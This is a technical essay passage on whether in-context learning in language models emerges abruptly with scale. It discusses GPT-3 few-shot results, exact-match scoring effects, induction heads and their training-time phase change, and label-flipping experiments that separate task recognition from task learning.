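On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, few-shot prompts lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7 to 22.0 percent but raised the largest model's from 76.2 to 86.4 percent. Wei and colleagues had this pattern in mind when they called a prompting technique emergent. So, at least on average, few-shot learning in this series roughly meets the first condition in their definition, which is that an ability is absent in small models and present in large ones.

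The second condition, unpredictability, is not met. Between the 125-million and 13-billion models, the mean few-shot gain rose by about 1.1 points for every doubling of parameters. Extending that line to 175 billion predicts a gain of 13.4 points, and the actual gain was 14.7. Using only the models up to 6.7 billion, the same method predicts 9.6 points, which is clearly too low. Most of that error comes from the arithmetic tasks. Over the other 32 tasks, the line through the smallest and the 6.7-billion models predicts 11.4 points, against an actual 12.0.

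Nobody would have known beforehand to leave arithmetic out, and an average over many tasks can be smooth even if some of them jump. These figures therefore can't show that the gain on any particular task was predictable. But the relocation objection is about ICL as a general capacity, so an average over many tasks is more relevant to it than three-digit addition.

### How steady improvement can look sharp

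The scoring rule may be responsible for some of the sharpness that remains. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p* raised to the power *L*. For answers of five tokens:

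| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |

Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount each time, but the score rises by 14 points and then by 42. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens and found smooth improvement instead of jumps.

The same arithmetic can make the few-shot gain grow when the per-token benefit of examples doesn't. Suppose examples always raise per-token accuracy by 0.1. In a small model they raise it from 0.5 to 0.6, so accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3 to 8 percent, a gain of 5 points. In a large model they raise it from 0.8 to 0.9, and the gain is 26 points. Measured by few-shot gain, the large model is about five times better at ICL, although examples improved per-token accuracy equally in both models. When a task requires long exact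 answers, a widening gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of improving ICL than it appears.

How much of GPT-3's arithmetic jump does this explain? Running the formula backwards gives a rough idea. If every three-digit sum had a three-digit answer and errors were independent, the few-shot scores would correspond to these accuracies per digit:

| Parameters | Whole answer correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
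|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.15% | 11% |
| 6.7B | 0.90% | 21% |
| 13B | 8.40% | 44% |
| 175B | 80.4% | 93% |

Guessing would get one digit in ten right, so the smallest model did hardly better than chance. Accuracy per digit nearly doubled while the exact-match score rose only from 0.15 to 0.9 percent. But the growth was still uneven. Accuracy per digit rose by about 9 points over nearly six doublings of parameters, then by 23 points in the next doubling. The calculation is crude, since some sums have four digits and one carrying mistake can make more than one digit wrong. Still, it suggests that exact-match scoring exaggerated the jump in arithmetic but did not create all of it.

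The other reason the increase can look sharp is the choice of model sizes. Among the first seven models, each has 1.7 to 2.8 times as many parameters as the one below it. The eighth has 175 billion, more than thirteen times as many as the seventh's 13 billion, or nearly four doublings. With no models in between, the graph would show the same two points whether an ability grew steadily over that range or appeared suddenly at 100 billion. On symbol removal, for example, few-shot accuracy rose by 40 points between the two largest models. That was the biggest increase in the series, but it works out to about 11 points per doubling, compared with about 17 between the 6.7 and 13 billion parameter models.

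Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replied to the argument about scoring in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He argued that we care about exact match for many tasks. Someone who asks for a sum has little use for an answer with only most of its digits right. This is a good reply to anyone who says that the jumps are unreal, because a model that gets 80 percent of sums right can do a job that a model with 8 percent can't, regardless of how its accuracy per token changed.

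A jump in usefulness can still be predictable. If accuracy per token improves regularly, a forecaster can extend that trend, raise the result to the right power, and estimate when the model will become useful. The forecaster must choose the smoother measure in advance, which is harder than finding one after the jump has happened. Wei's reply defends the claim that large models have abilities that small ones lack, but it doesn't show that those abilities are unforeseeable, which the strong form of the relocation objection also requires.

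### Newer language models and a model of DNA

Larger models usually have more prior knowledge of the tasks used to test GPT-3, and no scoring rule can fix that. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used tasks where prior knowledge helps little. They wrote 100 rules for transforming a string of eight bits, such as reversing it or flipping every bit, and had the model infer the rule from examples. In each prompt, two randomly chosen digits stood for 0 and 1. If 3 stands for 0 and 7 for 1, flipping every bit turns 33737733 into 77373377. They tested base models from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open-weight language models, and Evo2, which was trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. For Evo2, they wrote the bits as two of the four DNA letters.

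| Model | Accuracy with 1 example | Accuracy with 128 examples | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 13.4% | 23.6% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.1% | 28.5% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.5% | 29.4% | 15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.5% | 32.2% | 18.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14.0% | 33.8% | 19.8 |
| Evo2 1B | 13.1% | 30.8% | 17.7 |
| Evo2 7B | 14.5% | 41.0% | 26.5 |
| Evo2 40B | 15.0% | 41.1% | 26.1 |

With one example, all eight models score about the same, so the differences at 128 examples are much easier to attribute to ICL than the differences in the GPT-3 results. Gains here are measured from one-shot accuracy, because a string of bits without any examples gives no hint of the rule. In Qwen3, where every model was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, the gain roughly doubles as parameters increase 23-fold, with no sign of a jump. The standard errors are around 3 points, so neighbouring sizes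 are hard to tell apart. Even the smallest model improves with more examples, though at 128 it is the only one that does not significantly outperform always giving the most common answer in the prompt.

Evo2 gets much better between 1 and 7 billion parameters but doesn't improve further at 40 billion, even though the 40-billion model had nearly four times as much training data as the 7-billion one. ICL can apparently level off with size, at least on tasks like these. Evo2 also shows that a model can acquire ICL without training on human language. Breslow and colleagues confirmed this on a biological task, telling promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene) from other sequences. The 7-billion model got 48.2 percent right with one example, no better than guessing, and 63.6 percent with sixteen. When they shuffled the labels on those sixteen examples, accuracy fell to 50.2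 percent.

The scores depend heavily on how the prompt is written. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored only 12.5 percent on the simplest rule, copying the input unchanged. Yet Breslow and colleagues note that Qwen3 base models do this easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples in the usual way. The low score therefore doesn't show that 14 billion parameters are too few to learn copying from examples. The same concern applies to every threshold that researchers have inferred from a single prompt format.

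*The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (2025) suggests that examples can still harm small models. It compares prompts containing two examples with prompts containing none. The tests cover three older multilingual model families, BLOOM, BLOOMZ and XGLM, on languages that were in their training data and languages that were not. For text classification, larger models made better use of the examples in five of the six cases, and the examples made small models worse in four. For text generation, examples helped only BLOOM.

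Results are less consistent for models with further training after pretraining. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) reports the few-shot gain for such versions of Qwen3 on SIB-200, a test of sorting sentences by topic in many languages. The gain was 37.3 points at 8 billion parameters, 35.0 at 14 billion and 14.7 at 32 billion. On a legal classification task, the gains at the same sizes were 9.7, −0.5 and 1.5. The paper attributes this to the larger Qwen models extracting less information about the task from the examples. They may also need it less, as the largest GPT-3 model seems to have on TriviaQA.

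Google's Gemma 4 models show why such comparisons can reveal little about large models. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), the instruction-tuned version with 31 billion parameters scored 97.3 percent without examples and at least 99.9 percent in every condition with them. The 2-billion version scored 52.7 percent without examples and did worse in every condition with them. The larger model's small gain isn't evidence of weak ICL, because it could have gained at most 2.7 points. Measuring how ICL grows in current models therefore requires base models and tasks that even the largest can't do without examples. The bit-string experiment meets these requirements, unlike most benchmarks.

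## Induction heads: an abrupt change during training, at every model size

In-context learning (ICL) grows mostly gradually with size across finished models, but one form of it appears suddenly during training. Early in a training run, language models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and components called induction heads form at the same time. This change happens in models of every size above one layer, after about the same amount of training, and it leaves small and large models with about the same token-position score. So although ICL is nearly absent before the change and present after it, the change supports the relocation objection less strongly than it first appears to.

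### How an induction head works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position in the text. At first each vector represents only the token at its position, and attention heads in successive layers add information from other positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's position.

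Suppose a model has read these six tokens and must predict the seventh:

```
position    1      2       3      4      5      6
token       Ada    Quill   met    Ben    .      Ada
```

The natural guess is "Quill". Olsson and colleagues describe how two heads in different layers produce it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector at position 2 now represents "Quill, preceded by Ada".
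2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, "Ada", and compares it with the information each position holds about its predecessor. Only position 2 matches.
3. The induction head copies "Quill" from position 2 to position 6, which makes "Quill" more probable as the next token.

The same steps work for any tokens, including a name that never occurred in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore look for induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that knowledge of language doesn't help it predict the repeat. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more probable.

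A standard one-layer model can't do this. Its key at position 2 depends only on "Quill", so it doesn't show that "Ada" came before. A head could find position 1, which holds the same token as position 6, but copying from there would only give "Ada" again. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another method that also takes two layers, in which an earlier head copies the position of the previous "Ada" and a later head attends to the position after it.

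Adam Scherlis and other researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the account in two-layer models and reported the results in a comment on the paper. They replaced the previous-token head's attention with a rule that always picks the previous token, and this recovered 99 percent of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a rule based mainly on exact matches recovered about 65 percent, so the simple description leaves out part of what that head does.

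In larger models, some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines of text, each with two words and a number that depended on the types of the words. At "January bird", one head attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which has the same pattern of month and animal, and less to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, it put about 65 percent of its attention in the right places. This resembles few-shot learning, but Olsson and colleagues chose the examples by hand and offer them only to show that induction heads could do this.

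### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points during training. Most were small, with one to six layers, and six "full-scale" models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. In the models with at least two layers, the token-position score stayed below 0.15 nats until roughly 2.5 billion training tokens. By roughly 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training.

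Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also showed a bump there, which is surprising because the loss averages over so many tokens that most new skills don't visibly affect it. Olsson and colleagues call the event a phase change and compare it to ice melting. In their large models, it happened about 1 to 2 percent of the way through training.

The predictions that changed were the ones an induction head should affect. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a name that appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" the previous two times.

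The evidence that the change was abrupt is stronger for the small models than for the full-scale ones. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, each taken after twice as many training steps as the one before. The full-scale snapshots near the window were taken at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so only one falls inside it. The full-scale models clearly changed around this time, but the snapshots are too sparse to show whether they changed as sharply as the small ones. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order, which might have helped to synchronise their changes. But the phase change developed in the same way in some small models trained on a different dataset.

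Later work found that induction heads also form early in other models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten snapshots of each of three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token. Each model had at least three strong induction heads within roughly the first 2 percent of training, by 6 billion tokens in one model, 20 billion in another and 23 billion in the third. These figures are upper limits because the heads could have formed before the snapshots were taken, and the 20-billion-token snapshot was the earliest available for its model.

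In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared more than 1,400 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At every size, the models' predictions first resembled simple word frequencies, then the frequencies of longer and longer word sequences. They measured general prediction, not induction heads, but their results make it less surprising that small and large models go through the same change.

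### Whether induction heads cause the improvement

Induction heads and ICL may appear together because they have a common cause. A researcher can remove an induction head from a finished model to test whether ICL depends on it, but as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this doesn't show that the head's formation produced the ability.

Olsson and colleagues tested this by making induction heads easier to form. They changed the architecture so that each position's key became a mixture of its own key and the previous position's key:

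*new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)*

Each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", the key at position 2 in the example already contains information about "Ada", so one layer is enough. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the ICL that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models with them developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that models had failed to develop this ICL because they couldn't match on the preceding token.

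Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, across different small models and snapshots. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the ICL came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the token-position score. They suggest that the score rose because these removals made ordinary prediction worse, which left more for the context to improve.

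They ran no removals on the full-scale models, because the cost grows faster than model size. They grade their own evidence as follows, where MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that process each position separately:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to ICL | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
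| Induction heads account for most ICL | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, then, the claim that induction heads account for most ICL rests on correlation. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that large models have room for many other pairs of cooperating heads, which might form at the same time and account for more of the ICL.

The circuit can also change while the score stays flat. Xu compared the induction heads present when the circuit first formed with those present at the end of training, and found that only about a third of all these heads were in both groups. In one model, the two strongest early heads had almost entirely stopped behaving as induction heads by the end. Evidence about the phase change is therefore weaker evidence about how a finished model works. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments also suggest that the heads that matter for few-shot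 accuracy may be different ones altogether.

### The same score at every size

After the phase change, the token-position score is about 0.4 nats in models ranging from a tiny two-layer one to one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues list this among their unexplained curiosities, and it is the result that matters most for the relocation objection. To check whether the similarity depended on comparing positions 50 and 500, they also compared the last position in the context, the 8,192nd, with various others. The score still varied only slightly between models, and for some choices of position the small models did slightly better.

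Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, the losses of small and large models fall by roughly the same amount as the text goes on.

By this measure, ICL neither emerges nor improves with model size. This counts against both forms of the relocation objection. It also differs sharply from the few-shot results for GPT-3, where larger models gained more from examples on average. Someone who argues that ICL both appears abruptly and grows with model size may be drawing those two claims from different measures.

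The constant score doesn't prove that small models use context as well as large ones. The first 0.4 nats of improvement may be easier to get than the next 0.4. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the same reduction in loss is in some sense harder for a large model to achieve, because it has already made the easy predictions by position 50.

The other reason is that the first ten tokens are context too. A model that extracts more from them is using information in its prompt, which is what ICL means, but a score that starts at position 50 leaves this out. It is hard to say how much of the early advantage is ICL. Olsson and colleagues suggest that it may come partly from knowledge of the world, which lets a large model guess correctly from a few words where a small one needs more text. If some of it comes from better use of context, ICL does improve with size, but they report no size at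 which the early advantage suddenly appears.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" found only one size threshold, the step from one layer to two. Although a second layer also adds parameters, the smeared-key experiment shows that the one-layer models were limited by their architecture, not their parameter count. The experiment adds one trainable number per head, and the small models have twelve heads per layer, so twelve extra numbers were enough to give a one-layer model ICL. This threshold also can't explain differences between the models in the debate about emergent abilities, because even the smallest GPT-3 model has twelve layers.

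### Predicting when induction heads form

If the timing of the phase change depended on model size, small models might finish training before reaching it. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested what the timing depends on by training models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size (the number of text sequences in each update of the weights) and the context length (the number of tokens in each sequence). They also included six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family with public training snapshots.

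For each model they plotted the strongest head's score on the repeated-sequence test and located the point where it began to climb. With *B* for batch size and *C* for context length, the number of updates before that point was approximately

*U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)*

Take a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024. Here *e* to the power 13.26 is about 574,000, 16 to the power 0.37 is about 2.8, and 1,024 to the power 0.62 is about 73.5. Dividing gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so induction heads should start to form after about 46 million tokens. The formula gives these predictions for other settings:

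| Batch size | Context length | Updates | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

Larger batches and longer contexts reduce the number of updates but increase the number of tokens. The last row has the settings of the Pythia models, and its prediction is the same for all six. Xu's measurements of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fit this prediction fairly well. The head that became the model's strongest induction head showed no sign of the pattern at 0.5 billion tokens, a weak pattern at 1.1 billion and a very strong one at 6.3 billion.

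Predicted and observed token counts correlated at *r* = .986 across the 35 models that formed induction heads. When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the regression, it had no significant effect (*p* = .966). The best estimate was that making a model 140 times larger, roughly from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, would change the number of updates by about 1 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from about half as many updates to nearly twice as many. Size may therefore have a modest effect, but one far smaller than would be needed for small models to miss the change.

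The constants in the formula probably don't carry over to every way of training. Olsson and colleagues used a context length of 8,192 and about a million tokens per update. For those settings, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 370 million tokens, but they saw the change begin at roughly 2.5 billion. Their context length was well above those used to fit the formula, and in their small models they raised the learning rate slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the change. The two groups' results differ on when the change happens, but both found that the timing hardly depends on model size.

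Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues found none after a billion training tokens when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter. They then generated artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When the same token followed only 10 percent of the time, so that copying what came next last time was usually wrong, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred.

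### Why the change is abrupt

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports evidence against the idea that especially instructive text appearing just before the change causes it. The training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly through training, and samples from before or after the change worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the window where it occurs. Induction heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the samples in that window.

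A better explanation is that the parts of the circuit are of little use without each other. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer attention network to read pairs of items and labels and then give the label of a repeated item. A simplified version of the network shows the problem. Let *s₁* be how strongly the first layer favours the previous token, and *s₂* how strongly the second layer favours a match. With *N* pairs in the prompt, the share of attention that goes to the correct label is

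*e^y / (e^y + 2N)*, where *y = s₂ × e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + N)*

For eight pairs, the formula gives:

| First layer, *s₁* | Second layer, *s₂* | Attention on the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 4 | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | 4 | 9% |
| 4 | 4 | 67% |

The circuit needs both layers to work, so strengthening either one alone achieves almost nothing. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. While both layers are weak, a small change in either barely reduces the loss, so learning is slow. Once one layer improves, changes in the other reduce the loss more, and learning speeds up.

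Reddy's network first learned to guess one of the labels in the prompt, which requires no induction head. At most eight of the 32 possible labels appeared in any one prompt, so guessing among them raised accuracy from about 3 percent to 12.5 percent. This slow stage led to the induction head by training the final part of the network, the classifier, to read labels, so that attending to the right label could improve accuracy further. When Reddy made every label appear in every prompt, guessing among them gained nothing, and four of six networks got stuck on a poor solution.

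Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in a similar but simpler network, the parts develop in a fixed order. The output stage develops first, because even an average over everything in the prompt contains some information about the right label. The matching step in the second layer develops next, followed by the previous-token step in the first layer. Three adjustable quantities were enough to reproduce the whole process. They also proved that the time needed grows with the square of the number of pairs.

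In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of delay is common whenever a model has to find a few relevant tokens among many. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly over all *T* tokens, so the relevant one contributes only 1/*T* of what the head passes on. The weights that use this information therefore learn slowly, and until they have learned something, attending to the right token does not improve the model's predictions. In small transformers that had to recall one of several pairs, the delay grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made the delay almost five times as long. Repeating the relevant token within the prompt shortened the delay by up to a factor of four.

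These results seem to conflict with the formula for language models, in which a longer context means fewer updates. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, which is what the artificial tasks measure. In ordinary text, it also puts more tokens into each update and provides more repeated phrases to learn from, and these two effects seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

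*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more radical account. The researchers studied a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token, the first half of an induction head, and calculated the best attention pattern for a given amount of training data. With little data, the best pattern spreads attention evenly. At about 300 training sequences in their main example, a sharply focused pattern became better, and the best solution jumped from one to the other with no intermediate stage. They conclude that with standard attention no warning sign precedes the jump, so the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". In a simplified form of attention, the focused pattern developed gradually.

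This would support the strong form of the relocation objection, which requires ICL to be unpredictable. But Lavie and colleagues also derive a formula for the amount of data at which the jump occurs, and it closely matches the results from their trained networks. Their conclusion applies to someone who watches one system and extrapolates, but someone with a theory or results from other training runs can still predict the jump.

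### Emergence along another axis

The best defence of the relocation objection is that an abrupt change during training is still emergence. The ordinary meaning of the word doesn't require the change to come from adding parameters. A model that has seen 1 billion tokens has used less data and compute than the same model at 10 billion, and data and compute are both accepted measures of scale. If the less-trained copy lacks induction heads and the other has them, then ICL, as the token-position score measures it, was absent at a smaller scale and present at a larger one. Lavie and colleagues' result directly concerns the size of the training set. An objector could add that sudden changes matter for safety whichever axis they occur on, which Olsson and colleagues give as one of their reasons for studying the phase change.

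These findings are true, but they aren't enough to support the objection, because the reduction claim was meant to explain why large models can do tasks that small ones can't. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 60 to 120 times as many as Olsson and colleagues' models needed for the phase change. If GPT-3 models behave at all similarly, the smallest one had induction heads for nearly its whole training run. The phase change separates models that have barely begun training from those trained for longer, and the small models in the debate belong to the second group.

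If models of different sizes form induction heads after about the same number of training tokens, there is no single amount of compute at which the heads appear. Training takes an estimated six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 13 million parameters reaches 5 billion tokens after about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, and one with 13 billion parameters after about 4 × 10²⁰. The smaller model would therefore form induction heads with a thousandth of the compute.

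The change also fails the second condition in Wei and colleagues' definition, that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Its timing hardly depends on model size, so a developer can estimate when a large model will form induction heads by training a small one with the same data, batch size and context length. The change may still have surprised the first people who saw it.

The defence would be stronger if some other part of ICL appeared abruptly during training, but only in large models or so late that small models never reached that point. Zucchet and colleagues note that most reports of emergence in large models plot performance against compute, which leaves unclear whether model size or length of training is responsible. The evidence from induction heads doesn't settle this question for ICL as a whole, because the token-position score may miss the abilities that few-shot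 tests measure.

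## Which parts of in-context learning depend on model size

Worked examples can show a model which familiar task the user wants, and they can also teach it a new rule. Even small models can use examples to recognise a familiar task, but larger models are generally better at learning a new rule. This difference supports the relocation objection better than induction heads do. It mostly supports the weak form of the objection, that in-context learning (ICL) improves with model size, and gives much less support to the strong form.

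### Recognising a familiar task and learning a new rule

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls these two uses of examples task recognition and task learning. An ordinary prompt allows both, but changing the labels separates them. The correct continuations of the prompts below are "positive", "foo" and "negative".

```
ORDINARY LABELS
A warm and funny film: positive
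Two hours I will never get back: negative
I smiled all the way home:

UNRELATED LABELS
A warm and funny film: foo
Two hours I will never get back: bar
I smiled all the way home:

REVERSED LABELS
A warm and funny film: negative
Two hours I will never get back: positive
I smiled all the way home:
```

A model capable only of task recognition identifies the task as judging film reviews, then relies on what it learned about reviews in pretraining. It gets the ordinary prompt right, has no basis for choosing between "foo" and "bar", and wrongly answers "positive" to the reversed prompt. To get all three right, a model has to use how the examples in the prompt pair reviews with labels.

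Pan and colleagues define task recognition by this indifference to pairing. If a model only recognises tasks, then

*P(answer | query, input–label pairs) = P(answer | query, inputs, labels)*

The right-hand side contains the same reviews and labels, but no information about which label belongs to which review, so shuffling the labels would not change the model's predictions.

Learning to answer "foo" is still a modest kind of learning, because the model could already distinguish good reviews from bad ones and the examples only show which new word to use for each. When researchers also replaced every word of the inputs with some other word, even the largest models they tested did no better than guessing on almost all datasets. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn a new mapping by connecting it to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning an advanced form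 of task recognition.

### Models tested with unrelated and reversed labels

The experiment with scrambled words comes from Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They tested five families of models on seven classification tasks, usually with 16 examples per class. Three families came from OpenAI: GPT-3, its instruction-following successor InstructGPT, and Codex, which writes computer code. The other two were Google's PaLM, in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM.

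When Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels in the examples, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. They measured accuracy against the true labels, so a low score means that the model followed the examples. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7 percent, so the model reversed about 84 percent of its answers, assuming it left the rest unchanged. The accuracy of small models barely changed and often stayed above 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge about labels emerges with scale.

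The comparison can understate how much small models follow the examples, because they usually start with lower accuracy and so have less room to fall. A model that gets 60 percent right with ordinary labels would drop only to 40 percent if it reversed every answer, while one that starts at 90 percent would drop to 10. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than guessing on two of the datasets even with correct labels, so reversing the labels could have revealed almost nothing there.

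That GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, is also the most awkward case for the claim about size. With reversed labels, its average accuracy fell only to about the guessing rate, so Jerry Wei and colleagues counted it as a "small" model. This makes the claim that small models can't follow reversed labels partly true by definition, because a large model that fails the test is counted as small. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so their order by size is an assumption. If text-davinci-002 is about as large as GPT-3, the difference between them comes from further training.

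On one dataset, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, models of every size in every family tended to follow the reversed labels. Nobody knows why, but models may have only a weak prior link between these sentences and the words "subjective" and "objective", which would be easy to override. Whatever the reason, a small model's failure to reverse "positive" and "negative" doesn't mean it can't reverse labels at all.

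Unrelated labels are easier than reversed ones because the model has nothing to override. On film reviews, text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, scored 74 points higher with "foo" and "bar" than with reversed labels. So a model that can learn a new mapping may still not apply it when the labels already have a meaning.

With unrelated labels, accuracy jumped most clearly on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and rose well above it at 540 billion. This test used eight examples per class because the prompts were long. The two smaller Codex models also scored near chance, while the largest scored over 80 percent. Accuracy on hate-speech detection also jumped at the largest Codex model, but in PaLM it jumped earlier, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. On four of the seven datasets, even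 small models could beat guessing without many examples. The size at which task learning becomes visible therefore varies with the task, which is broadly consistent with Bonial and colleagues' "critical point."

Each dataset contributed only 100 test questions. With so few, a model that is guessing on a yes-or-no task can score from about 40 to 60 percent, so a modest ability in the 62-billion-parameter model could have gone unnoticed. Averages over six or seven datasets are much more reliable. PaLM also has only three sizes, and the largest is nearly nine times as big as the next, so steady growth could look like a jump.

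Small models can learn new labels in a way that doesn't carry over to slightly different text. Jerry Wei and colleagues gave InstructGPT models film reviews labelled "foo" and "bar" from the SST-2 collection, the Rotten Tomatoes collection or both. The table lists the models in their assumed order of size and gives accuracy in percent.

| Source of the examples | Source of the test reviews | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
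|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

The smallest model scored far above chance when all the reviews came from one collection. Its score fell to about chance when the examples and test reviews came from different collections, though the task was the same. Larger models seem to learn which label goes with which sentiment, while smaller ones may rely on something more superficial in the reviews.

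One experiment used numbers instead of language. The prompt listed points as rows of whole numbers, and the model had to work out from labelled examples which side of a hidden boundary a new point was on. With 16 numbers per point, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 percentage points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. But all three PaLM models could do the task with up to 8 numbers per point, and the one with 540 billion parameters was not noticeably better than the one with 8 billion. PaLM's limited prompt length ruled out harder versions. Jerry Wei and colleagues infer that some factor other than model size explains the Codex result. This weakens their general conclusion, because learning a new numerical rule is a purer test of task learning than learning new names for familiar categories.

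Instruction tuning also affects in-context learning. With unrelated labels, Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored 9.6 points higher than the base model of the same size, and nearly as high as the 62-billion base model. With reversed labels, instruction tuning made models less likely to follow the examples. Base PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 percent, but no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below guessing. The reversed-label test thus measures both how strongly a model relies on the usual meaning of a label and how well it learns from examples.

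### How each part changes with size

Pan and colleagues measured the two parts separately on 16 classification datasets, using base models from three families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), Meta's OPT (350 million to 66 billion) and Meta's LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). To measure task recognition, they kept the ordinary labels but assigned them to the examples at random. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed any wording that described the task. They randomly reassigned these replacements for every test question, because even "0" has a slightly negative meaning for these models. For comparison, they also used a normal prompt with correct labels.

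With random labels, accuracy was above guessing at every size and stayed mostly flat as models grew. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points and the smallest OPT model by about 5, and more examples didn't help.

With abstract labels, accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples, and it rose more steeply in larger models. Small models usually did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, and more examples made little difference. The largest models did clearly better with abstract labels once they had 32 examples. The rise was steeper for sentiment than for textual entailment, where models seemed to depend more on what they already knew. Pan and colleagues conclude that task learning is an emergent ability of large models and task recognition is not.

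Task recognition may improve with model size even though the line is flat. Random labels mislead a model that learns from them, so larger models might recognise the task better but also learn more from the wrong pairings, and the two effects could cancel out. The result does establish that small models have some ability to recognise the task.

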